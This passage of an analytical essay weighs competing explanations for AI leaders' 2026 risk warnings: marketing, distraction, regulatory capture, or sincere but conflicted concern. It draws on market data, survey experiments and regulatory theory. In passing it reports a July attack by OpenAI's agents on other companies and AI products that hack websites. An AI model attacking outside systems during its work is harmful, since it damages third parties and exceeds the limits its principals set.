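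The restriction did not last long. According to mythos.one, an independent website about the models, Anthropic released a successor in two forms on 9 June: Claude Fable 5 for anyone, and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users only. Both ran on the same underlying model, but Fable passed risky questions about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to a different one, Claude Opus 4.8.

A marketing department might have planned nine weeks of exclusivity followed by a general release, but a careful company would do the same if it needed time to build a filter and let others repair their software. The number of serious flaws that the partners fixed in those weeks would help to show which explanation is right. The Mythos warning is easier to verify than the one about GPT-2 because Anthropic described flaws in particular programs, which their owners could check, while OpenAI had predicted how people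 might behave.

### What the markets did in September 2026

AI share prices mostly fell on Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay on pacing. If warnings raise the value of AI companies, prices might have been expected to rise after such a prominent one. *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) reported that Nvidia lost 3.4 per cent, SpaceX 2 per cent, and SoftBank, a Japanese company with a large investment in OpenAI, 10.7 per cent. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, fell only 0.5 per cent, and more of its members rose than fell.

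*Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that an index of chipmakers was down almost 6 per cent that morning, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which spend heavily on AI, were up by between 1.4 and 2 per cent. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained that if AI stopped improving so quickly, the big technology companies could stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already had. Nvidia, by contrast, earns its money from the construction. Investors seem to have been working out who would lose orders in a slowdown, which has little to do with whether a dangerous product is attractive.

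Other news also pushed prices down that day. Oil rose above $105 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt briefly reached 5 per cent, and most traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) noted that Altman had also put off OpenAI's sale of shares until 2027. The delay gave SoftBank's shareholders a separate reason to sell, because they would have to wait longer for their money.

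Part of the fall soon reversed. The chipmaker AMD was up 3.48 per cent on Tuesday morning, according to International Business Times' *AMD Shares Rebound 3.48% as Chip Stocks Recover* (2026). Intel had dropped more than 5 per cent on Monday, but Moadel (2026) still called September a good month for the company in *Intel Rises 3% as Chip Contender Caps Off Surprisingly Strong September*.

The fall in share prices counts against a crude version of the advertising argument, in which any frightening statement from an AI leader raises AI share prices, but it is a poor test of the version Serazio defends. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded in September, so the shares that fell were mainly those of their suppliers and investors. Amodei had also proposed a slowdown, and a company can profit from a reputation for building powerful technology while its suppliers lose from a plan to build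 it more slowly.

A one-day fall in share prices also does not rule out a gain over several years. A share price reflects what investors currently expect, weighted by how likely they think it is. If they saw a one-in-five chance of a slowdown that would cut a chipmaker's value by a quarter, they would mark its shares down by 5 per cent, and the shares would recover once they decided that no slowdown was coming. Luria already doubted that a slowdown was coming, since no company had announced a halt to training. Meanwhile, a company known for its warnings might gradually win cautious customers, government contracts or, as people who suspect regulatory capture expect, rules that protect its lead. Investors could easily misjudge such distant gains in a single day's trading.

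The long-run record doesn't settle the matter either. Olson reported that by September many people expected Anthropic to sell shares at a valuation of $2 trillion, after years of warnings from its leaders. But its revenue had also grown very fast, and nobody can observe what the company would have been worth if it had sold the same models without warning of the danger.

### What talk of extinction may crowd out

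The best-known version of the distraction argument comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics research team, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. In March 2023 Musk and many others signed an open letter that asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored what companies were already doing. They accused the companies of exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale and concentrating power in a few hands, and warned about the spread of synthetic text and images. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose what they train their models on and take responsibility for what the models produce.

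Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote about the subject again later that year in Scientific American. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, summarise this criticism as a claim that speculation about future AI diverts attention from demonstrated harms and also suits technology companies. These harms include companies training models on copyrighted books and pictures without asking their creators, police arresting the wrong person after a faulty face match, employers and governments using AI to watch people, and data centres consuming large amounts of electricity.

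An essay in the science magazine Undark suggested that companies might prefer to discuss extinction because drawing attention to a hypothetical threat requires much less sacrifice from the people who build AI than dealing with the harm it does now. For example, a company that admits it trained on pirated books may owe the authors money, while warning that a future model might kill everyone does not yet create any debt. This reasoning is weaker when a company's leader asks for outside inspectors and a limit on the pace of development, as Amodei did in September, because those measures would burden his own company.

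In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the technology journalist Bode (2026) blamed the press as much as the companies. He thought news organisations funded by advertising had seized on Coxon's resignation and neglected a deadlier problem, the failure of US regulators to keep protecting the public. He listed things companies already do with automation, such as making it harder for people to get health care. He also accused Altman and Musk of exploiting the fear. Much of his essay attacks the idea that software is about to become conscious, but the warnings do not depend on that, because a system could escape human control without being aware of anything. Bode accepted that criminals might use AI to develop biological weapons or bring down a power grid, and that the alarm about automated hacking was largely genuine.

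According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel made a related complaint about academics in 2024, writing that researchers who denounce the harms of technology often study fashionable inventions that too few people use yet to be causing much harm. His argument implies that researchers should choose what to work on according to how much people are suffering now.

That rule would leave out disasters that have not happened. When the journal Nature urged people in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", *Big bang, low bar* answered with a basic principle of risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The two sets of concerns can also call for the same remedy. A law that made companies document their training data and let outsiders test their models would help with worries about both bias and loss of control.

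### Testing the distraction argument

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the results.

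Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each. In the second, they separately rated how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they answered all of these questions. The table gives the change in ratings of immediate harms among people who had read about existential risk, compared with the control group.

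| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment (3,000 people) | Second experiment (3,000 people) | Third experiment (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Distraction would produce negative numbers, but only one of the six is negative. Hoes and Gilardi had set out 69 hypotheses in advance, and they corrected for the few striking results that so many tests will produce by chance. After the correction, the fall of 0.42 narrowly missed statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Only the increase in the first experiment remained significant. The results of the third experiment imply that the headlines probably lowered the ratings of likelihood and impact by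 no more than about 0.2 points out of ten, if they lowered them at all.

The headlines about extinction did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. That gives Serazio some support, since it means the headlines raised people's opinion of AI's power, at least to do harm. Participants in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

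These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms. But they measured reactions to a handful of headlines in a single sitting, and years of coverage could have a different effect. Participants could also raise one rating without lowering another, whereas editors have limited space on the front page and legislators have limited time for hearings, so they may have to drop another topic to make room for extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, also treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

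Evidence about lawmakers is thinner, but some already make the distraction argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The committee did not think catastrophe could be ruled out, though.

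In a dispute over the European Union's AI Act, a remote fear shaped early drafts of the law. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), which draws on Vinsel's work, discusses software that supposedly reads people's emotions. The early drafts focused on the possibility that such software would manipulate the emotions of whole populations. Campaigners succeeded in steering lawmakers back towards the harm it was actually doing, but a better first draft would have saved them that effort.

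## The view that warnings are meant to shut out competitors

A risk warning could make money for a company even if it impressed no customers. If the warning led a government to adopt rules that established companies could afford and newcomers could not, the established companies would face less competition. David Sacks had this in mind in September 2026 when he described the pacing proposals as a bid for regulatory capture. Economists had developed the argument decades earlier from airlines, road haulage and the sale of alcohol.

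### Why an industry might want rules

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Governments can tax people and forbid them to trade, which no company can do, so an industry gains a great deal if it can use those powers for itself. A subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, so Stigler predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control who may enter.

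Many of his examples came from transport. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since 1938. In road haulage, the number of licensed interstate carriers fell steadily while the freight they carried grew immensely, even though firms were filing more than 5,000 applications a year. Industries also want governments to restrict substitutes for their products, as butter producers did with margarine.

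Voters put up with such rules because each voter loses very little. Stigler estimated that quotas on imported oil cost $5 billion a year or more, about $25 for each American. Few people would organise a campaign over $25, while the oil companies had strong reason to defend the quotas. As ProMarket (2021) explains, Stigler took this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, who thought that compact groups act together more easily than large, scattered ones.

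Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article now cited for it. He also overstated his case. A critical essay in ProMarket gives as the prime example his claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule", and his own evidence is more mixed than that. In the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks. Stigler found that limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railway journeys were long enough that trucks hardly competed with trains, and where the roads were better. The first two findings reflect private interests, but better roads suffer less damage from heavy trucks, so the public's interest counted too. Texas and Louisiana had a rule that more plainly protected railways. It limited trucks serving two or more railway stations to 7,000 pounds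 but let trucks serving only one carry 14,000, though these did the road no less harm.

Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), added the idea that critics of AI companies use most. While reviewing proposed federal rules in the 1970s, he was surprised to meet industry representatives who did not mind costly regulations and sometimes feared he would succeed in removing them. He compared this to support for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors must close that day. Yandle thought such alliances were most successful when the public was already worried about a problem and the supposed solution moved money from one group to another.

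Yandle's story doesn't require anyone to lie, and it leaves open whether alcohol is harmful. AI is unusual because one company can be both the Baptist and the bootlegger, with leaders who sincerely call for restraint and shareholders who profit from it.

Stigler's and Yandle's theories also predict different behaviour from a company seeking protection. In Stigler's account, industries do best when the public is not paying attention, so such a company would be unlikely to announce that its product might kill everyone. Yandle's account fits the warnings better, since public alarm gets the law passed. But alarm is hard to control, and a frightened legislature might adopt a much harsher law than the company wanted.

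### Compliance costs: an illustrative example

Safety rules can favour large companies because some costs do not depend on a company's size. Testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon takes about the same work whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million. In a hypothetical example, a law costs every AI developer $20 million a year in testing, audits and legal staff. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and 40 per cent for one that takes in $50 million. The smaller company would probably close or stop training its own models.

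The result changes if the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $2 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $50 million | 40% | 0% |

The exemption helps the smallest company but creates a problem for mid-sized ones. A company whose revenue grew from $490 million to $510 million would immediately owe the extra $20 million in compliance costs. It might delay growing or sell itself to a larger rival. Lawmakers could avoid this by phasing in the obligations as revenue rises.

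On the same figures, the largest company would gain very little by driving out one small rival, because it also has to pay $20 million. If it took over all of the rival's $50 million in sales and kept 40 per cent as profit, it would only break even. It would profit from the rule only if the rule removed many such rivals or stopped one that would have become large. A $20 million cost would also keep few companies out of frontier AI, where training the most capable models already costs far more. Fixed costs matter most to companies that train smaller models, so the argument depends heavily on whether the rule exempts them.

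### Licences, open-weight models and a frozen lead

A licensing requirement can keep out even a well-funded newcomer, because officials can delay or refuse permission. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, since the public will blame them if a model they approved causes a disaster but will never see the useful products a rejected company would have made. In an extreme case, the airline regulator admitted no new trunk airline for more than thirty years.

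Amodei moved closer to a licensing system in December 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. Sacks also called this plan regulatory capture. The pause seems poorly suited to shutting out competitors, because it would mainly delay the leading companies, whose models already do much of their research. The power to block a release is closer to what Stigler described, though officials could also use it against Anthropic.

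Rules could also restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. People in the industry often call them "open source". They compete with the models that frontier AI companies sell access to. Olson notes that open-weight models are generally cheaper and that businesses can build on them with their own data.

A law that never mentions open-weight models could still stop companies from publishing them. For example, it might require developers to watch for misuse and switch off a model that proves dangerous. OpenAI or Anthropic could do this because their models run on computers they control, but a company couldn't do it once thousands of people had downloaded its model. Such a law would give the closed companies a serious commercial advantage. However, the inability to recall a model is also the main safety argument against releasing a dangerous one openly,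 so people can't tell from the law's effect on competitors why someone supports it.

A slowdown could protect the leaders in a different way, by limiting how fast companies can improve their AI. Suppose the leading company scores 100 on some measure of capability and a follower scores 80. If the law lets each gain at most 10 points a year, and both do, the follower will still be 20 points behind after a decade. If the law instead caps everyone's score at 110, and both gain 10 points a year, the leader has to stop after one year and the follower catches up two years later. Amodei's December plan included a legal speed limit, which is worse for followers than a cap, but he meant it for AI that improves AI. Companies whose models contribute less to their research might not reach the limit.

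A slowdown would also save the leading companies money, because they could spend less on new models while still selling their existing ones. Cartels, in which competitors agree not to compete, tend to collapse because each member gains by cheating. Stigler observed that industries often want a body with coercive powers to administer their price controls, and a government that enforced a slowdown would similarly keep AI companies from cheating. A safety agreement is hard to keep for the same reason, so government enforcement again suits both the profit motive and the safety motive.

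### Ng, LeCun and Andreessen in 2023

Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, made this charge in an interview with The Australian Financial Review in October 2023. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him saying that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore creating fear of human extinction. He said he supported "thoughtful regulation" but thought that licensing AI would crush innovation. At a meeting of the World Economic Forum (2023), he said he had not expected to spend so much of the year persuading governments not to outlaw open-source software or make it impractical for many organisations. Ng also runs a fund that starts and backs AI companies, so he had a financial reason to want free models to stay available.

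Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were doing "massive corporate lobbying" and "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", Futurism reported. In The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he blamed calls for regulation on leading companies' belief that only they could develop AI safely, which he found "incredibly arrogant". Meta had built its AI strategy around its openly released LLaMA models, so limits on such models would have hurt his employer. Meta was also one of the largest technology companies in the world, not a newcomer that needed protection.

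Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), had borrowed Yandle's terms in an essay that June. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he thought the Baptists of AI were naive, the bootleggers were cynical, and "the problem with the Bootleggers is that they win". His version is harsher on the moral campaigners than Yandle's, which does not require them to be wrong. a16z later repeated the argument in an essay as the reason for its own political programme. Venture capitalists profit when small companies grow large, so a16z would gain from lighter rules, just as an established company might gain from heavier ones.

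People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture are also trying to influence regulation, and they often have money at stake. Ng, LeCun and Andreessen may still be right. On open models, Ng identifies a rule, a group it would harm and the companies that would benefit, and anyone can check these against a draft law. The claim that companies invented the fear to get the rule is much harder to support. Altman had written privately about holding back dangerous technology as early as 2015, when OpenAI had no lead to protect.

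### Sacks against Clark

In October 2025 the charge came from the White House, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published the text of a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to 404 Media, and said that companies should be open about what they were building and listen to people's concerns. Clark was frightened because signs such as AI systems' awareness of their own situation suggested that something complex was going on inside them that nobody could fully explain or predict. He said his view didn't depend on AI being conscious.

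On 14 October Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) described the post as the latest sign of a frustration that had been building for months. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

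Others with a stake soon joined in. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, which had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks in one word. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to impose AI laws on the whole country.

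A week after Sacks's post, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) answered the charge about start-ups. Amodei wrote that Anthropic worked with tens of thousands of them and that "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us". The California law that Anthropic had supported exempted companies with yearly revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

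The argument about customers is weaker than it looks, because a rule could burden start-ups that train their own models and compete with Anthropic without affecting the start-ups that build products on Claude and are its customers. The exemption in the California law is a better answer. A new company with $50 million in revenue would have no obligations under the law, whether it used Claude or competed with it, while Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, would have to comply.

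Sacks had a broader complaint, however, about the number of different state laws. If many states wrote their own rules, companies would need lawyers to follow all of them, a fixed cost that large companies bear more easily. Amodei also preferred a single national standard, but the two men disagreed about whether states should wait for Congress to write one. Neither Clark's speech nor Anthropic's support for the law shows that the company was frightening people as a strategy. Better evidence would be an internal document describing such a plan, or a proposal that would burden Anthropic's rivals much more than Anthropic.

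### The charge in September 2026

By September 2026 Sacks had left his White House post and was leading the president's council of science and technology advisers. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that, as the frontier developers, they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks also told them to stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process that would override product liability, the law that makes a company pay for harm its products cause.

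Liability has an advantage over licensing because it gives nobody control over who may enter the market. It works less well for very large disasters. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, so liability would give it too little reason to be careful, and after human extinction there would be no one left to sue. Governments can also combine liability with other rules. The European Union has its AI Act, and Constantin notes that from 9 December it will also treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, which means that an injured person need not prove the maker was careless.

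Sacks went further as the week went on, telling CBS News that the alarm was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He also suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated", according to Hallas' *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026). That is a different claim from saying that Anthropic would benefit from a slowdown. A company can benefit from a resignation it did not want, so showing that someone staged this one would require evidence of contact between Coxon and the people who supposedly planned it.

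The venture capitalist Bill Gurley shared Sacks's worry that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Olson reported that both men had raised this concern several times. Of the three, Gavin Baker came closest to Yandle's theory, since he could accept that Amodei was sincere, like the Baptists, and point out that Anthropic would profit, like the bootleggers.

All three men are investors, so their interests depend on which companies they have backed. A rule that protected the leaders would hurt investors in challengers, though it could help anyone who owned shares in the leaders. Some established companies also had reason to dislike restrictions on open-weight models. Olson lists the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft among those who have embraced such models. Most of the best ones come from Chinese start-ups, and American businesses that use them to save money might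 strongly oppose a government ban. That would make a ban harder for the frontier AI companies to obtain, even if they wanted one.

### Setting the terms of their own oversight

A more modest version of the argument is that the companies benefit from their warnings even if they shut no one out. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 27 September carried by ABC News, experts, analysts and former government evaluators said the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. The agency also suggested that the companies saw Coxon's resignation as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed money from investors. In this account, Coxon acted for his own reasons and the companies made use of the attention.

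An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" and noted that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models. OpenAI representatives had argued that independent auditors should check the companies' progress if the government would not regulate them.

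These replies do little to refute the modest version, because a company that asks for auditors can still try to influence who they are, what they test and who sees the results. AI companies can be expected to try, as can drug makers and banks, but whether the resulting rules would be bad depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Congress had been about to pass a strict law, a company's offer to arrange its own inspections could have been a way to avoid it. But Trump had dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax and shown little interest in regulating AI. A federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already tested some models, but companies submitted them voluntarily. With no strict federal law expected, inspections on the companies' own terms could still have been better than having very few.

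Temporary arrangements could harm competitors if they last. A government that later writes a law may copy the tests and procedures that the leading companies already use, and competitors would then have to adopt methods designed around someone else's products. Yandle gives a medieval example in which London's weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth woven in the realm to match London's dimensions.

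### Small companies and justified rules

Exemptions for small companies are a good answer to the simplest form of the theory, because a company that wanted to shut out start-ups would not propose to exempt them. Stigler himself found that small firms often get more through politics than they would from the market. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8 per cent. Legislators listen to small firms because they are numerous and popular.

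But exemptions do not protect mid-sized challengers, and a revenue threshold does not address a slowdown or a ban on open-weight models, either of which could affect companies of any size. Exemptions also weaken safety protections, because a small company with a highly capable model could be as dangerous as a large one, although the cost of training such a model makes this uncommon.

A rule that helps established companies can still be right. Conversable Economist (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman defended Stigler's broader insight but rejected his more absolute claims. Large firms can afford to prove that new drugs are safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, but few people would abolish drug trials for that reason. The US banking reforms of 2010 made banks safer, or at least aimed to, and the reforms' costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

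Whether an AI rule is worth its effect on competition depends on how likely and how severe the danger is. Suppose a rule costs the public $10 billion a year in higher prices and lost inventions, and the disaster it guards against would do $10 trillion of damage. The rule would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will consider the $10 billion wasted, while someone who fears extinction will consider it a trivial price. Proof that Anthropic would profit from the rule wouldn't change its costs or benefits to the public, but it would be a good reason to have someone else estimate the danger. Governments could also reduce the advantage to large companies by paying for the required tests, so that a small developer would face the same safety standard without the $20 million bill.

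## The view that the leaders are sincere but compromised by guilt and self-interest

Some of the AI companies' harshest critics accept that the leaders sincerely fear what they are building. They still distrust the leaders, because a person can believe their own warning and yet be badly placed to act on it. If the leaders acted, they could lose money, power or the belief that their life's work has done some good. Most of the critics who took this view in September 2026 wanted strict rules written by somebody other than the companies.

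### Dave Karpf on concern and commerce

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made the fullest case of this kind five days after Amodei published his essay on pacing. Karpf, who studies internet politics at George Washington University, thought Amodei's concern was genuine, which he would not say of Altman or Musk. But he wrote that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Anthropic was winning the AI race, telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and had not postponed its share sale.

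In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a summary for his newsletter, Karpf (2026) put the point more strongly, writing that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". Karpf's own remedy suggests that "cannot" goes too far. He wants the law to hold AI companies liable when their products hack websites, and he expects that they would then slow down to avoid ruinous fines. If so, a government can bring a company's interests into line with its leader's conscience, and Karpf really doubts only that conscience can do this alone.

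He applied this to the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. Supervisors inside banks have influence because the government requires them and can punish the bank, while Anthropic was inviting its evaluators in. Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argued that an evaluator who did similar work beside its employees for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply to join the company, and that one whom Anthropic's own backers paid just as well would hardly be independent. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

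The comparison supports his point about money better than his point about government. American law already required listed companies such as Enron to have an outside audit, and Andersen failed anyway. In response, Congress in 2002 barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors. A legal duty to admit evaluators would therefore need similar rules about who pays them and who checks their work.

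Karpf's weakest claim is that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier AI company. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported that he, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. Karpf is right that Amodei wants the government to require things Anthropic already does, which suits Anthropic. But a company that adopted a practice because it thought it necessary would also want its rivals to adopt it.

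A week before his reply to Amodei, Karpf (2026) argued in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that most AI safety researchers belong to the Rationalists, an online community devoted to clearer thinking, and have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. If he is right, a warning signed by a hundred of them is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgements. The argument applies less to scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, who became worried late and came from outside that community.

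Karpf admits a difficulty with his own position, which is that he does not trust the Trump administration to regulate AI either. He puts his hopes in local fights against data centres and in a financial crash that would weaken the companies, but neither would show whether a particular model was safe. Lawsuits fit his argument better, because people harmed by an AI company can sue without the administration's help.

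### Accepting the danger and rejecting the messengers

Two days after Amodei's essay, the digital rights group Fight for the Future issued *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), a statement by its director, Evan Greer. She wrote that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should believe them about the danger. The two claims are consistent if the danger rests on evidence the billionaires do not control, such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents, which the companies they attacked could describe for themselves. People also tend to give more weight to an admission that hurts the speaker's interests than to a self-serving promise. Critics who regard the warnings as advertising would reply that this admission doesn't hurt the billionaires' interests.

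Greer wanted Congress to listen to independent experts, researchers and the communities AI affects most, and to hold companies responsible for harm they have already done. She also wanted rules that would not undermine open models or entrench the largest companies. Andrew Ng agreed with her on that last point, although he thought the fear of extinction was exaggerated and she thought AI might threaten humanity. Timothy Noah (2026) took a similar position in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. He called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but he opposed leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

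Tom Wheeler has made the institutional case at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. He chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telephones, after running trade associations for the cable and mobile industries. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), he and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, wrote that "Power does not regulate itself." They see a more immediate danger in a handful of people making the important decisions about AI, and answering mainly to themselves and their shareholders, than in machines escaping control.

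Wheeler and Baer cite the record of the large internet companies. They argue that the loss of privacy and the spread of misinformation resulted from business decisions in which the companies kept the savings and left society with the harm. They want an expert federal agency that can set obligations and enforce them. They also want other businesses to have access to AI models and computing power on fair terms, which would take some market power away from the leading companies, as a plan concerned only with safety might not.

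Wheeler's argument applies whether or not AI leaders are sincere. In a 2024 piece for Brookings, he and Blair Levin warned that without enforceable standards, some companies would cut corners for profit and leave society to bear the consequences of unsafe products. Sincere leaders suffer most from such competition, because caution costs money and careless rivals can take their customers. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, from September 2026, examines how to make AI laboratories take decisions in the public interest.

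The Trump administration soon gave him an example. On 29 September technology executives met the president at the White House. That week they signed a voluntary safety pact, discussed in WNYC's *On AI, Trump Calls for 'Self-Regulation'*. In Brookings' *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler objected that the pact left the companies free to define their own oversight. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

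Other industries offer some exceptions. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators created a body to inspect one another's plants, and many specialists credit it with making them safer. But those operators also knew that a federal regulator could shut them down. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) proposed something similar for AI. At a meeting of the G7, a group of large democratic economies, AI executives had offered to set common standards with governments. The commentary recommended accepting the offer if civil society also helped write the standards and governments could enforce them. However, a regulator may come to serve the industry, as Stigler thought the airline regulator had.

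### Oppenheimer, Hinton and Bengio

Some people suspect that warnings relieve the guilt of those who issue them. A leader who feels responsible for a danger can describe it publicly, ask governments to act, and then feel that the duty has passed to someone else. The relief is immediate, even if no government acts and the company carries on as before. Paul Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, similarly complained that Altman and Amodei talk as if they were "passive witnesses to an inevitable danger which someone else should prevent", though he saw this as misdirection rather than remorse.

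People usually compare these leaders to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In October 1945 he told President Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands, and two years later he said in a lecture that physicists had "known sin". The mathematician John von Neumann, who had also worked on the bomb, reportedly joked that people sometimes confess a sin in order to take credit for it. His joke combines two explanations of AI leaders' warnings, that they express guilt and that they are a form of advertising.

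Oppenheimer also lost his security clearance in 1954, partly because he had advised against developing the hydrogen bomb in 1949. The comparison favors AI leaders on timing, since they are speaking before a catastrophe and he expressed remorse after the bombs had destroyed two cities. But he worked for a salary on a weapon that the government owned, and it counts against AI leaders that they hold stakes in their companies and decide what to release.

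Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks made modern AI possible. According to The New York Times, when people asked how he could work on something dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that scientists who see something "technically sweet" go ahead and do it. He had stopped saying this by the time he left Google in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work because of how people could misuse AI, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have".

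Hinton's departure from Google also removed a conflict of interest that the heads of AI companies still have, since listeners no longer had to wonder whether he was protecting an employer. According to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, he said he had left so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google. He added that Google had acted very responsibly, so he was not leaving in protest.

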